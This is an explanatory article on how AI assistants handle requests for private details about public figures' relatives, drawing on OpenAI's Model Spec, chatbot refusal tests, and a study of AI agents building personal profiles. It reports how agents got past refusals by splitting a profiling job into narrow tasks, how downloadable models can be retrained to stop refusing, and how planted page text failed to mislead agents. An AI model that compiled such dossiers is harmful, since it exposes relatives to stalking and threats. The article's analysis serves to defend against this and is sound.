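OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Virtualization Review (2024), the first draft, from May 2024, required the assistant to withhold people's private or sensitive details even when they were already on a website. This rule conflicts with data brokers' usual defence that republishing public information does no harm. But the draft also said that what counts as private depends partly on context, so the assistant still had to decide whether, for example, the name of a minister's brother was private.

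OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a revision in 2025, gives violating someone's privacy as an example of something the model should never explain in detail. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) rules out any use of the models for persecution or mass surveillance. It also has two rules that aren't specifically about privacy but matter a lot for relatives.

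Under one of OpenAI's rules, a model must refuse to help a user who reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information to someone else. For example, if a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate the volume if the user merely mentions a bomb, but not if the user asks for help building one. By the same reasoning, a model could tell a sports fan when a college team plays next, but not someone who has just said they want to scare a judge whose daughter is on the team. If the purpose is unclear, the model should usually assume the best and help. It should never ask about the purpose to decide whether to refuse, because a dishonest user can invent a good reason in seconds.

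The other rule lets the model rework material the user supplies. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should make it, because the user already has the information. The rule would not cover a request to add each graduate's parents or home address, since the model would have to add information the user didn't supply.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A search for a judge's sister affects her even though she is not part of the conversation.

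In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and reports that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information in explaining the purpose of its top-level rules. Neither users nor companies that build products on the models can switch these rules off. Mowshowitz dislikes the change because OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm. For a judge's family, the two concerns are hard to separate, since an exposed address matters mainly because someone might go there to hurt them.

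These principles protect people in general. They protect a senator's brother as they would any other private individual, and the assistant has to recognize for itself that being related to a senator puts him at greater risk.

The Spec is also a statement of aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI's usage policies for customers refer to the Spec as the document that governs its models, according to *OpenAI · Usage Policies* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

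Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as relying more on character and virtue. Rules are easier for outsiders to check. A model that relies on judgment might do better with a case no rule covers, such as a request about a judge's former son-in-law, but it might also be easier to persuade to help. The assistants' actual responses to requests are better evidence than either kind of document.

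### What happened when people asked

In January 2026 Sherman asked four chatbots whether they could give him "someone's home address". Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused. Claude replied that this would mean sharing private information without the person's consent, and Meta AI offered to talk about something else.

Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might look. Gemini named four people-search sites and described several kinds of public record. ChatGPT described similar sources without naming any sites, and noted that some people, such as judges and police officers, have legal protection. When Sherman then asked for the ten leading people-search companies, ChatGPT listed ten. Both chatbots warned him that it is illegal to use an address to stalk or threaten someone.

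Sherman considers ChatGPT's behaviour slightly better because each extra question makes the search a little harder. A family trying to remove its listings needs the same list of people-search sites, so a chatbot that refused to name any would be no help to that family.

Sherman's test was easy to pass because it named nobody, so the chatbots had no address to reveal. Futurism's test of Grok provides stronger evidence because the reporters used real names, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined those requests too. But ChatGPT does not refuse reliably. In May it gave the journalist Novak his own old address.

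ChatGPT also invited Sherman to explain why he wanted an address, so that it could guide him "safely and appropriately". That comes close to asking about his purpose, which OpenAI had told its models not to do.

#### Requests for a whole profile

Assistants refused much less often when Chen and colleagues asked them for everything they could find about a person instead of just an address. The requests were about the 30 academics described earlier, who had agreed to take part. The table gives each model's refusal rate.

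| Model | No web search | Web search | Search and reasoning | Maker's "deep research" mode | Researchers' own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | Not tested | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not tested | 30% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Qwen3 Coder refused 29 of the 30 requests when it had no web search, but none when it did. It should have refused more often with search than without it, because without search the models' answers were almost entirely wrong and could hardly have exposed anyone.

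Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 requests in Google's deep research mode, which runs long searches and writes a report. It refused one when run in the researchers' own agent. Google had probably added a filter or stricter instructions to its product. If so, a company can block this kind of profiling, but people who build their own software on the same model may avoid the block.

A rate of zero doesn't mean that these models would have given out anyone's home address. Much of an academic's profile consists of publications and jobs, which an assistant has good reason to supply. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently. Nobody appears to have published a newer test of how current models respond to doxxing requests. The closest is *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which got harmful content from all 23 models it studied in every one of 15 broad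 categories. These include a privacy category that covers doxxing, but the study does not show how often a model would give a stranger an address.

#### Telling the model to refuse

Chen and colleagues also tested a simple defense, a standing instruction telling the model to refuse privacy-related tasks. They tried it with four models at four stages of their agent's work, and it blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was GPT-4o, which stopped 6.9% of attempts at the stage where the agent draws conclusions from what it has found. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers counted garbled output as a successful block.

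The instruction probably failed because an agent gives the model one narrow task at a time. No single task looks like a request for somebody's private details, so none triggers a refusal. This is good evidence against relying on a written instruction alone. It is weaker evidence against filters that examine the whole request, and Google's deep research mode suggests that those can work.

The researchers also tested whether people being profiled could defend themselves by putting text on a personal page to distract an AI agent or feed it false facts. This worked at most 0.23% of the time on any of the four models, so a judge's son couldn't protect himself by adding such text to his website.

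### Deciding whether to answer

An assistant can't know who is asking. It can only choose a response to everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Let q be the share of them who mean harm, B the value of an answer to each of the others, and H the harm to the relative if someone gets to them. Let d be the amount by which the answer raises the chance of that harm. Answering does more good than harm if

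(1 − q) × B > q × d × H

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask for the home address of a judge's daughter, and one of them wants to hurt her. The address is worth 1 unit to each of the other 999, and the harm if the attacker reaches her is 50,000 units. If having the address raises the attacker's chance of reaching her by 10 percentage points, the expected harm from answering is 5,000 units and the total benefit is 999, so the assistant should refuse.

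If the attacker could easily have found the address on a people-search site, d might be only one percentage point. The expected harm then falls to 500, and answering is the better choice. So the dispute over whether data brokers already give attackers all they need is largely about the size of d, which nobody has measured.

But the benefit in this example is probably too high. Most people with a good reason to contact the daughter would do almost as well with an office address or a forwarded message. If her home address is worth only 0.2 more to them than those alternatives, the benefit drops to about 200 and refusing is again the better choice, even with the lower figure for d.

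Adding up the benefits and harms also lets a small convenience for 999 strangers offset a danger to one woman who never agreed to that exchange, so a company could reasonably give her safety extra weight.

Who a request is about and what the user wants to know both help an assistant estimate the value of answering and the risk of harm. Questions about a public figure's work are usually more valuable to the public than questions about a private individual, and someone who means harm is more likely to target a relative of a controversial judge than most other people. A home address or a child's timetable helps a stranger reach someone, while a job title usually helps much less.

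It also matters whether the assistant would be combining facts, because a list that exists nowhere else can raise d a lot even if every entry is public. Finally, the conversation may reveal the user's purpose. People who have spent ten minutes raging about a judge have a higher q as a group than people who have been asking about court procedure, though someone can be angry with a judge without planning to frighten the judge's family.

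### Five requests

If a user asks what shares a senator's husband owns, the assistant should answer fully. Although he is a private individual, members of Congress must publicly declare their spouses' investments so that voters can look for conflicts of interest. The assistant can also compare the shares with the senator's votes. It should give the date of the declaration and explain that the form shows ranges of value instead of exact sums. If the user then asks where the husband goes in the mornings, the innocent first question doesn't justify answering the second.

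**Which school does this judge's daughter go to?** The assistant should refuse, whatever reason the user gives. A stranger who knows the school knows where and when to find her, and people who need to know, such as her friends' parents, can ask the family. The federal law on judges' personal data lists relatives' schools among the details it protects. The refusal should also leave open whether the judge has a child. "I can't discuss a ten-year-old's school" would confirm that the judge has a daughter and reveal her age. If the daughter is an adult running for office, the assistant can say where she got her degree, because that is ordinary biography.

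Suppose a user who says they are a reporter asks whether a company owned by a minister's brother won a government contract. The assistant should help without asking for proof that the user is a reporter, because anyone may check whether a minister's family profits from public money. Helping requires the assistant to connect the brother to a company, the company to a contract, and the contract to the minister's department, so combining facts can't be a sufficient reason to refuse.

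The main danger in this case is a false match, because another man with the same name might own the company. Several of the accusations against judges' relatives described earlier proved unfounded when checked. The assistant should give its source for each connection and say how certain the connection is. A company register may include the brother's home address, which the assistant could use to tell two men apart without including it in the answer.

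A user might ask an AI assistant to list an athlete's relatives and the towns they live in. Each entry might be harmless on its own, since the parents may have given interviews and a sister's town could be in a wedding announcement. But the complete list would give an angry gambler several people to threaten and help in finding them. Hardly any ordinary purpose requires such a list, so the assistant should decline to make it. It could still share what the athlete has said publicly about growing up, or mention a brother who also plays professionally. Complaining about a lost bet doesn't reveal an illicit purpose, but saying that the athlete should "pay for it" probably does, and the assistant should then withhold even the details it would normally share.

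**I'm a judge. What can strangers find out about my family?** This is the hardest of the five requests because it is legitimate if the user is telling the truth, but a full answer would give a lying user a dossier on a judge's family. Refusing would deny an honest user help in protecting their family. Chen and colleagues used their agent's reports to help volunteers send specific removal requests, which got both original pages and copies taken down. Some volunteers also stopped posting on risky platforms or unlinked their accounts.

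One solution is to report the exposure without repeating the information. The assistant might tell the judge that two people-search sites list an adult son's current address and explain how to opt out, but leave out the address. A real judge loses little, since the family knows where the son lives. An impostor still learns which sites to check, so this reduces the danger without removing it. A company could go further by offering full reports only to users who prove their identity and by asking each adult relative for consent. Parents could reasonably consent for young children, but a judge's brother may not want the judge, or an AI company, to see everything a search finds about him.

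### What it costs to refuse too much

Neither the Futurism test nor Sherman's included legitimate requests, so an assistant that declined every question about a public figure's relatives would pass both. It would also be useless in cases like those of the senator's husband and the minister's brother. Nobody appears to have measured how often assistants wrongly refuse questions about relatives. A good test would pair legitimate requests with harmful ones, such as a question about a spouse's declared shares and another about the same spouse's home address, and score the assistant on both.

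Refusing journalists' requests about relatives harms the people they write about as well as the public. For example, a false claim spread about the charity run by Judge Bates's wife. An assistant that refused to discuss a judge's wife could not have helped anyone disprove the claim, which would have kept spreading without any help from AI.

Genealogists often ask for lists of relatives, most of whom are dead. An assistant could help freely with a senator's great-grandparents and become more careful as the search reaches living people. Someone looking for a lost half-brother is harder to help, but the assistant can explain how tracing services and adoption registers work. Some of them pass on a message and let the other person decide whether to reply.

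Process servers, who deliver court papers, often need a current home address, sometimes for a public figure's relative, and a lawsuit may stall without one. But professionals have other sources, including paid databases open only to verified customers, so a chatbot's refusal usually makes their work slower and more expensive without losing them the case. People who represent themselves in court have fewer options, but an assistant can still tell them how to ask the court to allow another way of delivering the papers.

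Clumsy refusals hurt families most, because they lack access to professional databases and may already be frightened. Grok sensibly refused to give Novak his own phone number, since it could not check who he was, but the refusal also shows why families need a way to prove their identity.

### Where refusals fail

Refusals work best against someone who asks a direct question in a single conversation. Assistants find it much harder to recognise a harmful project split into separate requests, as the failed instruction in Chen and colleagues' test shows. The 2026 Spec may help a little. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI added a section on using earlier conversations and other context, and a note that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. The second addition matters for agents that pass tasks to other agents. Neither addition helps when a user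 spreads questions across different companies' products.

False purposes are harder to handle, because a stalker can claim to be a reporter and the assistant has no way to check. Demanding a press card would shut out freelancers and ordinary citizens. It seems better to give only answers that would be acceptable even if the stated purpose were false. The contract question passes this test because a stalker gains very little from learning that the minister's brother won a road-building contract, but the school question fails it no matter who asks.

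Some models come as files that anyone can download and run. Whoever runs such a model controls its instructions, can retrain it to stop refusing, and can connect it to web search without the maker knowing. In Chen and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's downloadable models refused no requests in any of the three modes. Rules for ChatGPT or Claude don't apply to people who run their own models, but those rules still matter because someone who is angry for one evening is more likely to open the chatbot already on their phone than to set up a model.

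### Defences outside the model

Some protections work even when the model fails to recognise a bad request. For example, a company could remove people-search sites from the search results its assistant sees, so that the assistant couldn't repeat a data broker's listing however the user phrased the question. This would have stopped at least some of Grok's answers, which came from a data broker.

A broker filter would miss everything that comes from other sources. The address ChatGPT gave Novak was in a government document. Chen and colleagues' agent found its information about the academics mostly on university and academic websites, professional networks, and social media. The filter would have made little difference to those profiles, though it would probably protect people with ordinary jobs better, because less of the information about them comes from universities. It would also hide broker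 listings from families who want them removed, unless the company lifted the filter for users who had proved their identity.

Account monitoring is poor at spotting a single request for one address, but it can detect that somebody has asked about the children of 40 judges in a week. OpenAI describes blocking, checks for unusual activity and responses to reports as additional safeguards, and says the model itself often has too little context to recognise misuse. Monitoring could also help the police afterwards. If whoever sent the pizzas to judges' relatives had used a chatbot to find those relatives, the company's records might identify the sender.

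The drawback is that the company has to watch its users. A crude system would flag a reporter investigating 40 judges' investments, and the reporter might stop using the assistant if staff could read the questions. Before the company closes an account, a human reviewer should check what the user asked about, because questions about 40 judges' shareholdings are very different from questions about their children's schools.

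#### Honouring removal requests

A company can also agree to suppress details about people who have a legal right to have them removed. A judge's sister could send one request to each major AI company, and those companies' assistants would stop giving out her address, whichever website they found it on. No court appears to have decided whether the duty to remove information within 72 hours, under the federal law on judges' data, applies to a chatbot that looks up an address only when asked. To block the address, each company would have to store it, along with the fact that she is a judge's sister, and keep that file secure.

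The response to such concerns has been patchy so far. Chen and colleagues found that services that use AI to combine information often kept showing profiles, some with phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts. When they reported the problems to the platforms, some never replied, two asked for details, and only one indicated that it intended to act.

Removing information from the original website works against more AI systems than any of the other measures, because neither ChatGPT nor a downloaded model can retrieve a page that no longer exists. Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers limit the personal information they post in the first place. A university could announce a prize using a student's initials, strip location data from photos before posting them, and stop linking people's profiles without permission. Students may want the credit, so the university should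 let each one choose whether to be named.

AI companies have less reason to support this approach. Sherman says the big American developers lobby for a broad right to collect anything "publicly available" because they train their models on it. Data brokers rely on the same right to copy property records and publish people's addresses. He thinks developers may well stop their chatbots from giving out addresses, but doubts that they will stop defending this right.
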